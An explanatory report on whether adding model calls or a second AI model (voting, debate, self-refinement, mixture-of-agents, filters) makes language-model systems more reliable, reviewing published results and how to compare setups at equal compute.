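# Evidence that adding a second AI model makes a system more reliable

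## How several models are combined, and why people expect it to help

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. People use it by sending a question or an instruction, called a prompt, and reading the response. Each exchange is a call. A simple chatbot makes one call per reply, but many newer systems make several. They put the same question to a model repeatedly and take a vote, use one call to criticise the output of another, or add a second model at the end to block bad answers before anyone sees them. Developers and vendors often say that this makes a system more accurate or safer.

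### Why repeated calls give different answers

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The software usually picks partly at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Early picks matter a lot because the rest of the answer builds on them.

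Even temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post, Horace He describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests are running. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users cannot choose temperature zero for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

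A second call to the same model can produce a different answer, which may be right when the first was wrong. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM-540B a school problem in which Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The model had to find the distance between the stops. The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25 miles. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, but sampling also produced solutions that reached 25, by more than one route.

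### Five arrangements

**Sampling and voting.** The system samples several solutions independently, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. If five samples on Henry's trip gave 25, 40, 25, 25 and 35, the system would return 25. Wang, Wei and colleagues named this self-consistency. They reasoned that many correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. The method fails when too many samples make the same mistake. If three of the five had left out the last 15 miles, the system would have returned 40. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

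**Debate.** In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer separately. The system then added the other copies' solutions to each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer, for a set number of rounds. Such debates usually end in a vote. On Henry's trip, the copy that answered 40 would now receive a solution that places the second stop at mile 45. In one of the paper's examples, a puzzle about a chest of gems, a copy that first answered 225 changed to 560 after one exchange and to the correct 595 after another. A copy can also change from a right answer to a wrong one. Du and colleagues found that the models tended to agree rather readily, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. An older safety proposal, also called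 debate, has AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

**Draft and review.** One call writes a draft, another criticises it, and a third uses the criticism to revise it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model with a different prompt for each step, and repeated the loop up to four times. This is usually called self-correction, because the model reviews its own work. Other systems use a different model as the reviewer. If a draft answered Henry's problem with 40, a good reviewer would point out that 60 − 20 is the distance from the first stop to the end of the trip. But a reviewer might also approve the 40, or object to a correct 25 and get it changed.

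**Merging drafts.** *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the models that write drafts proposers and the model that combines them the aggregator. The aggregator's prompt contains all the drafts, a warning that some may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to write a better answer instead of copying one. The full design stacks several layers, and every model in a layer receives all the drafts from the layer before. If the drafts give the answers 40, 25 and 25, the aggregator writes its own solution instead of taking a vote, so it can follow one good draft over several bad ones or be misled by one persuasive bad draft. Merging also works for letters and essays, which don't have matching answers to count.

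A **filter** is a final model call that reads the question and the finished answer, then either lets the answer through or blocks it. It can't correct a wrong answer, only block it, so that the user gets a refusal or a human takes over. It can just as easily block a correct answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a system that withholds answers when the evidence for them is missing. In a 50-item test on three models, the system answered when it should have abstained in 0 to 4 percent of cases. On two of the models, it was over-cautious on 10 percent of the answerable items. A plain instruction to abstain had already reduced the rate of unsupported answers to zero on those two models, so the system could not lower it further.

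### The reasons for expecting a gain

Part of the case is statistical. Suppose a system takes a majority vote of three answers, each right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are right is 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or about 84 percent. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the vote is right only 75 percent of the time. Answers from one model come from the same training and presumably share many blind spots, which is the main argument for adding a different model. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that some models follow complicated instructions well, while others are better at code.

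People expect reviewers to help for a different reason. Madaan and colleagues compare self-review to a person who rereads a curt email and softens it before sending. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. One reply is that checking can be easier than solving. For example, it is easy to add up the legs of Henry's trip. If the middle leg is 25, the total is 20 + 25 + 15 = 60, and if it is 40, the total is 75. Not every task has a check like that.

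### One model many times, or several models

A multi-agent setup consists of several interacting model calls. In a multi-model setup, the final answer depends on at least two different models. People often confuse the two, and much of the evidence for "several AIs working together" comes from multi-agent setups that use only one model.

Self-consistency draws every sample from a single model, and Self-Refine also uses one model throughout. Du and colleagues ran all their main experiments on copies of one ChatGPT model. Their only test with two different models had 20 problems. Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two solved 17 in debate, but a gain of three problems over ChatGPT is weak evidence. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested even mixture-of-agents with a single model writing all the drafts.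 According to *X-MAS* (2025), most multi-agent frameworks run every agent on one model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) makes the same observation and reports that one agent working through the roles in turn, in a single long conversation, performs about as well as several agents running on the same model.

The mixture-of-agents paper separates the effect of having more drafts from the effect of using different models. It measures the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each reply with a reference model's. The aggregator scored 47.8 percent with one draft to work from, 56.7 percent with six drafts from one model, and 61.3 percent with six drafts from six different models. So about two thirds of the improvement came from having more drafts, and one third from using different models. Other groups disagree about how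 much using different models matters, and even about whether it helps or hurts. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), merging several drafts from one strong model beat mixing models on many benchmarks, whereas *X-MAS* reports gains of up to 8.4 percent on a mathematics test from switching to different models.

### The results that set expectations

Three papers did the most to create the belief that extra model calls improve answers. All three report scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like Henry's, but each makes a different comparison.

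The largest gain comes from self-consistency. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 56.5 percent with one greedy answer and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 samples, a gain of 17.9 points. The same model gained less on commonsense questions, between about one and six points, and the smallest model in the study gained only 3.2 points on GSM8K. These figures compare 40 answers with one, but Wang and colleagues also ran some fairer comparisons. With another Google model, LaMDA-137B, they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and voted over the 40 greedy answers. This scored 19.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 17.1 for a single answer and 27.7 for a vote over 40 ordinary samples, so the sampling itself helped, beyond the number of answers.

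Du and colleagues tested three copies of ChatGPT on 100 GSM8K problems, with two rounds of debate. A single answer scored 77 percent, an answer that the model had reflected on 75, a majority vote 81 and debate 85. On arithmetic expressions, debate scored 82 percent and the vote 69. The vote is the comparison that matters because it also uses several answers, but it used only three, while the debate used nine by Huang and colleagues' count. Later tests that gave both methods the same budget had mixed results: Huang and colleagues found that voting did better, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate did the same or worse, and Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate did slightly better.

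Self-Refine compared a model's revised output with the same model's first attempt on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. On writing replies in a conversation, GPT-4 as judge preferred GPT-4's refined reply 74.6 percent of the time and the original 25.4 percent. On mathematics, however, GPT-4 went only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5's score did not change. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own solutions in 94 percent of cases. The gain on mathematics rose above five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, but a user who had such a source would hardly need the reviewer. They also tested whether extra attempts alone could explain the result, and human raters still preferred one refined output to all of four plain samples. Huang and colleagues later showed that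 on at least one task, a better first prompt outperformed the entire process of feedback and revision.

### What "reliable" can mean

These papers mostly measured average scores. "More reliable" most commonly means a higher average, though a buyer may care more about something else.

An average gives every error the same weight, but in systems that act on the world, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). One assistant might handle 90 of 100 requests correctly and make formatting errors on the rest, while another handles 95 correctly but deletes the customer database in one of its five failures. The second is more accurate, but few people would call it more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues score this aspect of reliability as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They leave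 the score out of their overall reliability average because good conduct 99 percent of the time would otherwise hide a disaster in the remaining one percent.

Reliability can also mean that a system warns when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues divide this into calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It discriminates well if its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones. Across the 15 models they tested, calibration had improved noticeably in recent releases, but on one of their two benchmarks discrimination had not.

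Voting can warn users about unreliable answers with almost no extra computation. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlates with accuracy, so a user can trust an answer with 39 votes out of 40 more than one with 15. Debate tends to destroy that signal, because the copies persuade one another to agree. Du and colleagues saw debates settle on wrong answers that the models then confidently affirmed. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model on hard exam questions was on average 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it corrected itself alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debating with copies of itself. Ordinary scoring does not penalise the loss of this signal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward a guess over an admission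 of uncertainty, so a setup that always commits to an answer can rank higher while producing more plausible falsehoods.

Reducing unsafe outputs is a separate goal, and filters are usually added for that purpose. An accurate output can still be unsafe. If a user asks how to make a poison and all five samples give the same correct recipe, a vote will return it. A filter may block the recipe, but it will also block some harmless answers by mistake, so a stricter filter can make a system safer but less accurate.

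## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare it with

"Reliable" can mean so many things that a promise of a more reliable assistant is too vague for a test to refute. If average accuracy stays flat, the developer could suggest that the worst errors became rarer or, if they didn't, that the benefit appears on other tasks. To prevent this, the developer has to specify before the test which model is being added, what role it plays, which tasks and measure will be used, and what the system will be compared with. An invented example of a claim that a test could refute is "When model B reviews model A's drafts on these 500 tax questions, more of the final answers are correct than when model B answers alone."

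The same two models can do well or badly depending on which role each one has. Wunderlich and colleagues combined a large Llama model (70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) with a small one (8 billion) in a mixture-of-agents system. When the large model wrote the drafts and the small one merged them, the system answered 69.6 percent of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly. With the roles swapped, it scored 52.9 percent, below the 64.3 percent that the large model scored with a single answer of its own.

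*The More the Better?* (2026) compares agent teams with single agents on a financial review task, and its results depend on the measure and the alternative. It reports how seven predictions turned out on four models. The team caught more of what the study calls masked defects than a single agent did on two models, but it raised more false alarms on three. The study predicted that the two would do equally well on "bare" defects, but the team caught more of them on three models. When the alternative was a majority of three draws instead of one agent, the team had a clear lead on masked defects on only one model, Haiku 5.5, by 8.7 points. On Qwen3.5 27B, where the team had beaten the single agent, its lead over the three draws was 1.3 points, well within the noise.

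### The comparison arms

An arm is one version of the system in a test. Suppose a company adds model B to review model A's answers and advertises a 9-point gain. The table gives invented scores for five arms and shows what each comparison can reveal.

| Arm | Score (invented) | Lead of A with B | What the lead measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70% | 9 points | The whole change for someone who used A before, whatever caused it |
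| A reviewing A in a fresh session | 72% | 7 points | The effect of giving the reviewer's job to B instead of A |
| A sampled and voted, at matched compute | 77% | 2 points | Whether B is a better use of the budget than more answers from A |
| B alone | 78% | 1 point | Whether A still contributes anything once B is available |
| A with B | 79% | | |

The advertised 9 points are real, but a customer could get 8 of them by replacing A with B, and 7 by asking A several times and taking a vote. In the self-review arm, A needs to review the draft in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. B wouldn't see that conversation either, so the two reviews would differ only in the model.

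These five arms omit an important comparison, B with the same extra compute. If voting raised B's score by 7 points, as it did A's, B would reach 85 percent and beat the combination by 6 points. A test that gives extra calls only to the weaker model therefore favours the combination. B reviewing its own drafts in a fresh session is worth including for the same reason.

Comparing a setup with B alone is one case of comparing it with its best single member, the model that scores highest when it works alone. A tester should pick that model using separate questions, because the top scorer on the test questions may have come first partly by luck. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of language models fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their expert member, even when the team was told which member that was. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone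 else's, and larger teams did so more.

Any setup in which models read one another's work also needs to be compared with the same models answering separately and voting, because beating the best member doesn't show that the discussion helped. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, mixed debate teams of weak and middling models beat the single answers of their best members by ten points or more in 19 combinations of team and task. But in those cases the same models gained more by voting without discussion (16.4 points) than by debating (13.5 points), so the benefit came from mixing the models rather than from their discussion.

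### What counts as equal compute

Matched compute means that every arm may use the same amount of some stated resource. The choice of resource can change the result. In another invented example, a question is 100 tokens long and every answer is 300. One arm takes nine separate answers from a model and votes. The other runs a three-round debate among three copies of the model, which also produces nine answers. But in each round after the first, every copy has to read the question again along with all the earlier answers, including its own.

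| Measure | Vote over nine answers | Debate | Debate relative to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1.00 |
| Total tokens, read and generated | 3,600 | 11,700 | 3.25 |
| Price, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one | 2,880 units | 4,500 units | 1.56 |
| Estimated processing time | 0.49 seconds | 0.60 seconds | 1.23 |

The last row uses the formulas and hardware of Wunderlich and colleagues. A model reads its whole prompt at once, so reading speed is limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch all the model's parameters from memory, which is much slower. Requests that run together share each fetch. For the large Llama model on eight Nvidia A100 chips, with 16 requests at a time, the formulas give about 0.18 milliseconds per token written and 0.014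 milliseconds per token read, so writing a token takes twelve or thirteen times as long as reading one.

Now suppose the debate scores 80 percent and the vote over nine answers scores 79. The two methods use the same number of calls and generated tokens, so debate does better when either is held equal. But the debate uses as many total tokens as 29 separate answers, and if a vote over 29 answers scores 81 percent, debate does worse when total tokens are held equal. Both conclusions would be correct, because they compare the methods on different resources.

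Real measurements differ in much the same way. Ferreira and colleagues found that, averaged over five tasks, debate used 1.06 times as many generated tokens as a vote with the same number of answers, 1.61 times the running time and 3.42 times the total tokens. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, debate used 16 percent fewer generated tokens than the vote but 3.36 times as many tokens in total. The studies that disagree about debate did not all count the same thing. Wunderlich and colleagues, who found debate slightly better than voting, matched the methods by estimated time, which gives little weight to rereading.

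The right measure depends on who is asking. Calls are easy to count and are a fair measure when they all go to the same model and the answers are about equally long. Counting calls is misleading when the models differ in size, since each token takes nearly nine times as much arithmetic on the 70-billion-parameter Llama as on the small one. Generated tokens suit a researcher who wants to know whether reading other answers makes a model's own writing more productive. Total tokens matter when transcripts grow long, because rereading them costs money and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

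For a user waiting at a screen, time matters most, and it depends on what can run in parallel. Nine separate answers can all start together, while each round of a debate has to wait for the one before. To estimate delay in mixture-of-agents, Wang and colleagues counted only the most computationally demanding drafting model in each layer, because the others run at the same time. That is reasonable for delay, but it leaves out most of the computing that somebody pays for. They also point out that users cannot see the first word of a reply until the final layer begins.

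Price is the natural measure for a buyer choosing between models from different companies, and often the only one available, since companies rarely publish model sizes. Wang and colleagues used the prices that providers listed on 22 May 2024, so their comparison holds only until those prices change. At those prices, a two-layer mixture cost about as much as GPT-4o and scored 1.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, the instruction-following test.

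Whatever the measure, the tester should check how much each arm actually used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 3.2 points ahead of voting. They then found that their software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of the intended 40,960. The limit cut off many of the separate answers used for voting, whereas debaters could use one another's work and finish sooner. With the full allowance, debate was 0.6 points behind. Neither gap was statistically significant, so chance could readily have produced either one, but the error changed which method appeared to lead.

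### Song's test of a second reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran many of these arms in a single experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. The five errors in a piece were all of different types, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction. Song then compared ten kinds of review, running each three times on every piece, for a total of 900 review sessions.

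Claude reviewed its own work in four of the ten: in the session that produced it, a second time in that session, as a sub-agent also given the original request, or in a fresh session given only the finished piece. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

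When each reviewer worked alone, the outside models had no clear advantage over Claude. Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are correct. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 percent and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini Flash scored 24.0 percent with the request and 27.0 percent without it, no better than Claude reviewing in its original session (27.1 percent).

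In the headline comparison, one fresh-session Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 percent). The 14-point gain had a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both percentages come from the top of their ranges across all the combinations of runs, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7 percent) beat the best Claude pair. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0 percent.

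The two models noticed different errors to some extent. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, but only 35 were found by both. However, GPT-5.4 also found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so the mixed pair may have done better just because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews tests whether the benefit comes from using a different model or an abler one. If only ability mattered, the two GPT-5.4 reviews should find at least as many errors as the mixed pair, and if the difference between the models mattered, the mixed pair should find more. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a lead of 4.1 percentage points with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3. The mixed pair could be several points better or slightly worse, so the experiment doesn't separate the two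 effects or show that the pairs are equal.

A factorial design would help separate the benefit of an outside reviewer from the reviewer's own skill. In Song's experiment, Claude wrote everything, so every outside reviewer was also a particular model with its own level of skill. Suppose instead that models A and B both write pieces and both review all of them, and that on A's pieces, A finds 40 percent of the errors and B finds 50 (the numbers are invented). If B is simply the better reviewer, it will also find more on its own pieces, perhaps 50 percent to A's 40. Outside reviews and self-reviews then both average 45 percent, so being an outsider brings no benefit. But if having a different model review the work is what matters, A will find 50 percent of the errors on B's pieces and B only 40. Outside reviews then average 50 percent and self-reviews 40.

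To test pairs, each author's work would need two reviews by A, two by B, and a pair with one review from each. Song proposes varying the writer, the reviewer and the context independently. Context needs to vary because none of the outside reviewers saw the conversation that produced the work, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of a new model and a fresh context add to each other. The test would also need several models at each level of ability, since Song had only one at each, and any of them might have unusual strengths.

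Other features of the experiment limit what a buyer can conclude from it. The pairs used equal numbers of calls, but Song recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviews, so the cost per error found is unknown. Two thirds of the Claude reviews in the first run were in English, but the matching program searched for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings. Around 70 percent of what the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews flagged matched no planted error, though some of it may have been real faults. A second review adds more of these unmatched flags, but the measure for pairs counts only errors found.

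The type of work also seems to matter. On code, a fresh Claude session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7 percent against 37.2), but on tutorials all six kinds of outside review beat all four kinds of self-review. Song didn't test these differences for significance. In a check on published reviews of 900 model answers from another benchmark, the gain from mixing was 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Those data differed too much from the main experiment to confirm or contradict its results.

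### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Mixture-of-agents raises the same problem for models that write drafts. Wang and colleagues found that six different draft writers scored 61.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 56.7 percent for one model used repeatedly, but this gain depends on which model is repeated. The lower figure matches their score for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the only draft writer. When WizardLM, another of the six models, wrote all the drafts, the score was 63.8 percent, higher than with all six.

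*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tested this directly. Its method, Self-MoA, still merges drafts but takes all of them from the best single model. With the same six models, the same aggregator and seven calls in each arm, the mixture scored 59.1 percent and Self-MoA with WizardLM scored 65.7 percent. A larger mixture with 13 calls scored 65.4 percent. Equal numbers of calls to different models don't use exactly equal compute, but Self-MoA's lead over the seven-call mixture is large. Self-MoA still used two models in this run because Qwen merged WizardLM's drafts. The result is therefore evidence against mixing the models that write the drafts, not against using a second model at all.

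A further experiment used three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics, in 13 different mixtures. In every subject, six drafts from the best model for that subject beat every mixture. On code and mathematics, even a single answer from the best model for the subject beat every mixture. The best mixture on mathematics scored 67.6 percent, while the mathematics model alone scored 69.6. Comparing that mixture only with the general model, which scored 53.8, would have shown a gain of nearly 14 points.

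Repeating the best model works only if the developer knows which model that is. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* also tested Self-MoA on a blend of the three subjects, without information about the subject of each question. Self-MoA then had to use the model with the best overall average, the coding model, and scored 59.7 percent. Two of the mixtures scored slightly higher, the better one reaching 60.0 percent. A system that could recognise each question's subject and choose the specialist would have scored 62.7 percent.

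The paper's explanation is that the quality and variety of drafts both help, but quality helps more. Across about 70 combinations per subject, it estimated how the final score changed with the average accuracy of the draft writers and the variety of their drafts. A typical increase in accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 points on general knowledge, 4.5 on code and 4.7 on mathematics, while a typical increase in variety went with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Adding a weaker model increases variety but lowers average quality. Wunderlich and colleagues saw the same thing with their Llama models. Three large draft writers in a two-layer system scored 70.1 percent, while three large and two small ones in a deeper system scored 67.5 percent.

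Variety should therefore help most when the models are about equally good, though the evidence on that is mixed. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tested two models that each scored about 66 percent alone on general knowledge. Three drafts from each led to a score of 70.7 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for six drafts from one model and 71.3 percent for six from the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared three answers from the best model with three from a mixture of six models of roughly similar accuracy. The mixture scored 2.7 points higher on average, and the paper calls the effect supported in one regime but not established.

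*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports much larger gains on Formal Logic, a set of logic questions. With four or more agents, a mixture of three models consistently beat the strongest of the three at the same number of agents. The largest gain was 14.3 points, with eight agents. The strongest model with the same number of agents is the right comparison, so this result makes a general rule against mixing models hard to defend.

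The way a system combines answers may account for some of the disagreement. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) varied both the team and the method of combination across 42 tasks. Choosing one of the candidate answers worked far better than merging them, and merged answers lost to a single model more than 80 percent of the time. The paper argues that variety helps only if the system is good enough at picking the best candidate. But Wang and colleagues had earlier found that merging clearly beat having a model select one draft on AlpacaEval 2.0. A developer who tests a mixture should therefore try both methods with the mixture and with the best single model.

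## Debate and voting tested at equal compute

A majority vote over several answers from one model can raise accuracy a lot, without a second model or any discussion. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 70 percent accuracy and makes its errors independently. A majority of three answers is then right 78.4 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1 percent. A developer who adds a second model usually adds more answers as well. Comparing the new system with a single answer from the old one therefore can't show whether the second model was needed, because more answers from the first might have produced the same gain.

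Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. If the model has a 40 percent chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority of three independent answers is right only 35.2 percent of the time, and the majority of nine only 26.7 percent. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, but it still needs more votes than any single wrong answer.

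In practice, voting adds far less than 20 points, mainly because some questions are harder than others. Another invented model also averages 70 percent, but out of 100 questions, it has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 60, a 60 percent chance on each of 20 and a 5 percent chance on each of the other 20. A vote over nine answers would get practically all of the first 60 right (up from 57), about 15 of the next 20 (up from 12) and none of the last 20 (down from 1), raising the score to about 75 percent. A different model could help with the last 20 questions if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

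Wunderlich and colleagues measured difficulty by asking the 70-billion-parameter Llama model each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions 20 times. On questions it got right more than three quarters of the time, using 15 to 20 times as much compute raised accuracy only from 94.4 to 96.6 percent. On questions it got right less than a quarter of the time, the same increase raised accuracy from 8.4 to 17.4 percent. These figures average over voting, debate, self-correction and mixture-of-agents. The questions had up to ten options, so a right answer could win a vote with a small share.

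### Early replications

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct check on the original debate result. They used the same prompts as Du and colleagues, with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, but tested all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K instead of 100. With a single answer per question, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7 percent.

| Answers used | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
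| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

A vote over three answers, with no discussion, produced most of debate's gain over a single answer. The second round of debate used three more answers and lowered debate's score by 0.2 points, whereas adding three more answers to the vote raised the vote's score by 2.9 points.

Debate might have lost because its settings were poor. In *Should We Be Going MAD?*, Smit and colleagues (2024) compared several debate designs with voting and other methods. The debates did not reliably win with their original settings, but some did much better after tuning. Results depended in particular on how strongly the prompts told the debaters to agree, and with the right level of agreement a debate could beat every other method in the study. However, trying many settings gives debate more chances to score well by luck. A fair test would tune debate and voting on one set of questions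 and compare them on another.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Debate often failed to beat a single model that reasoned step by step or took a majority vote over its own answers, even when debate used more compute. Debate improved when the debaters were different models, and the paper recommends mixing them. But different models can also vote without debating, so mixed-model debate still needs to be compared with a vote among the same models.

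### Larger tests on small models

Ferreira and colleagues made that comparison as part of a much larger experiment. They tested 23 openly available models from eleven developers, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the first debates, three copies of one model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. Each task had 100 problems, and the table shows averages over all 23 models.

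| Task | Single model | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate and voting each beat the single model by four points on average. They differed clearly only on commonsense questions, where voting led by 2.3 points.

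The single-model scores may be too low. In later rounds, a lone model was prompted to double-check its answer, which can make a model abandon a right one. One small Llama model working alone scored 17 percent on MMLU, below the 25 percent or so expected from guessing among the four options. This doesn't affect the comparison between debate and voting, but it may exaggerate the gains of both over a single model.

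On a fifth task, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims that could be checked against the articles, 55.6 percent were right after debate and 64.6 percent were right in nine separate biographies. The researchers pooled the claims from all nine texts, so the higher figure doesn't describe a single text that a user could receive. Nobody can take a vote over biographies, so the gap is weaker evidence for separate answers than its size suggests.

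For the mixed debates, Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine votes from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4 percent and voting 89.4, a difference of 1.04 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, voting led by 0.93 points. Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 comparisons, each of which covered one team on one task. Giving more accurate models more weight in the vote increased voting's lead to 1.35 points. Although voting scored higher overall, mixed teams corrected more errors through debate than copies of one model did, overturning 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities against 42.9 percent.

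There were exceptions. Teams of only strong models did 0.44 points better by debating. Teams of five agents from four models did about as well as a vote over 15 answers, and on MMLU, the teams with two agents running their weakest model beat the vote by 2.8 points.

Some developers give copies of one model different personas instead of using different models. Ferreira and colleagues tried this with 50 unusual personas, such as a Roman jurist and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. The most varied teams averaged 81.9 percent, 2.5 points below a plain debate. Variety doesn't explain the lower score, because teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse. On GSM8K, they scored 4.3 points below a plain debate.

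*The Cost of Consensus* tests whether debaters benefit from the content of each other's answers. Each team consisted of ten copies of a small model (seven or eight billion parameters) and worked over three rounds. In one condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers before revising its own. In a second, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, which the study calls noise. In a third, it saw only its own earlier answer. The tasks were a set of hard university-level exam questions and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large and unusual numbers.

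| Task and model | Debate | Noise | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Exam questions, Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Copies that revised alone scored higher than debaters in all six rows, even though debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Copies that read unrelated work also scored higher than debaters, who read relevant answers, in five of the six rows. Debate was significantly worse than the better control for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. The unrelated texts contained sound reasoning and might have offered useful methods, so these results don't prove that the other copies' answers were worthless. But if those answers were the reason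 debate works, debate should have easily outscored reading unrelated work.

All three arms ended with a vote among ten copies, so these results don't show that one model does well by checking its own work, although the paper describes them as a success for self-correction. The first prompt also asked for an answer in no more than four lines, so revising may have helped mainly by giving the models more room to reason. In a further test, a single copy with ten times the output limit did at least as well as the debate and used far fewer tokens.

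### Why discussion might add nothing on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute most of debate's gain to voting and use a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, each debater assigns a probability to every possible answer and picks the answer it states at random according to those probabilities. Each time it sees a debater give an answer, it raises the probability it assigns to that answer.

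Suppose the probabilities are balls in an urn, and three copies of a model share an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. Each copy draws a ball, states that answer and puts the ball back. Then a new ball goes in for each stated answer. On average, 2.1 of the new balls are for the right answer, which makes 9.1 out of 13, or 70 percent again. In a single round of debate the share can rise to 77 percent or drop to 54, but the average stays the same. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

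In this example, a vote before any discussion is right 78.4 percent of the time. One exchange between the copies uses more compute and lowers that to 78.0 percent, because the copies then tend to make the same mistakes.

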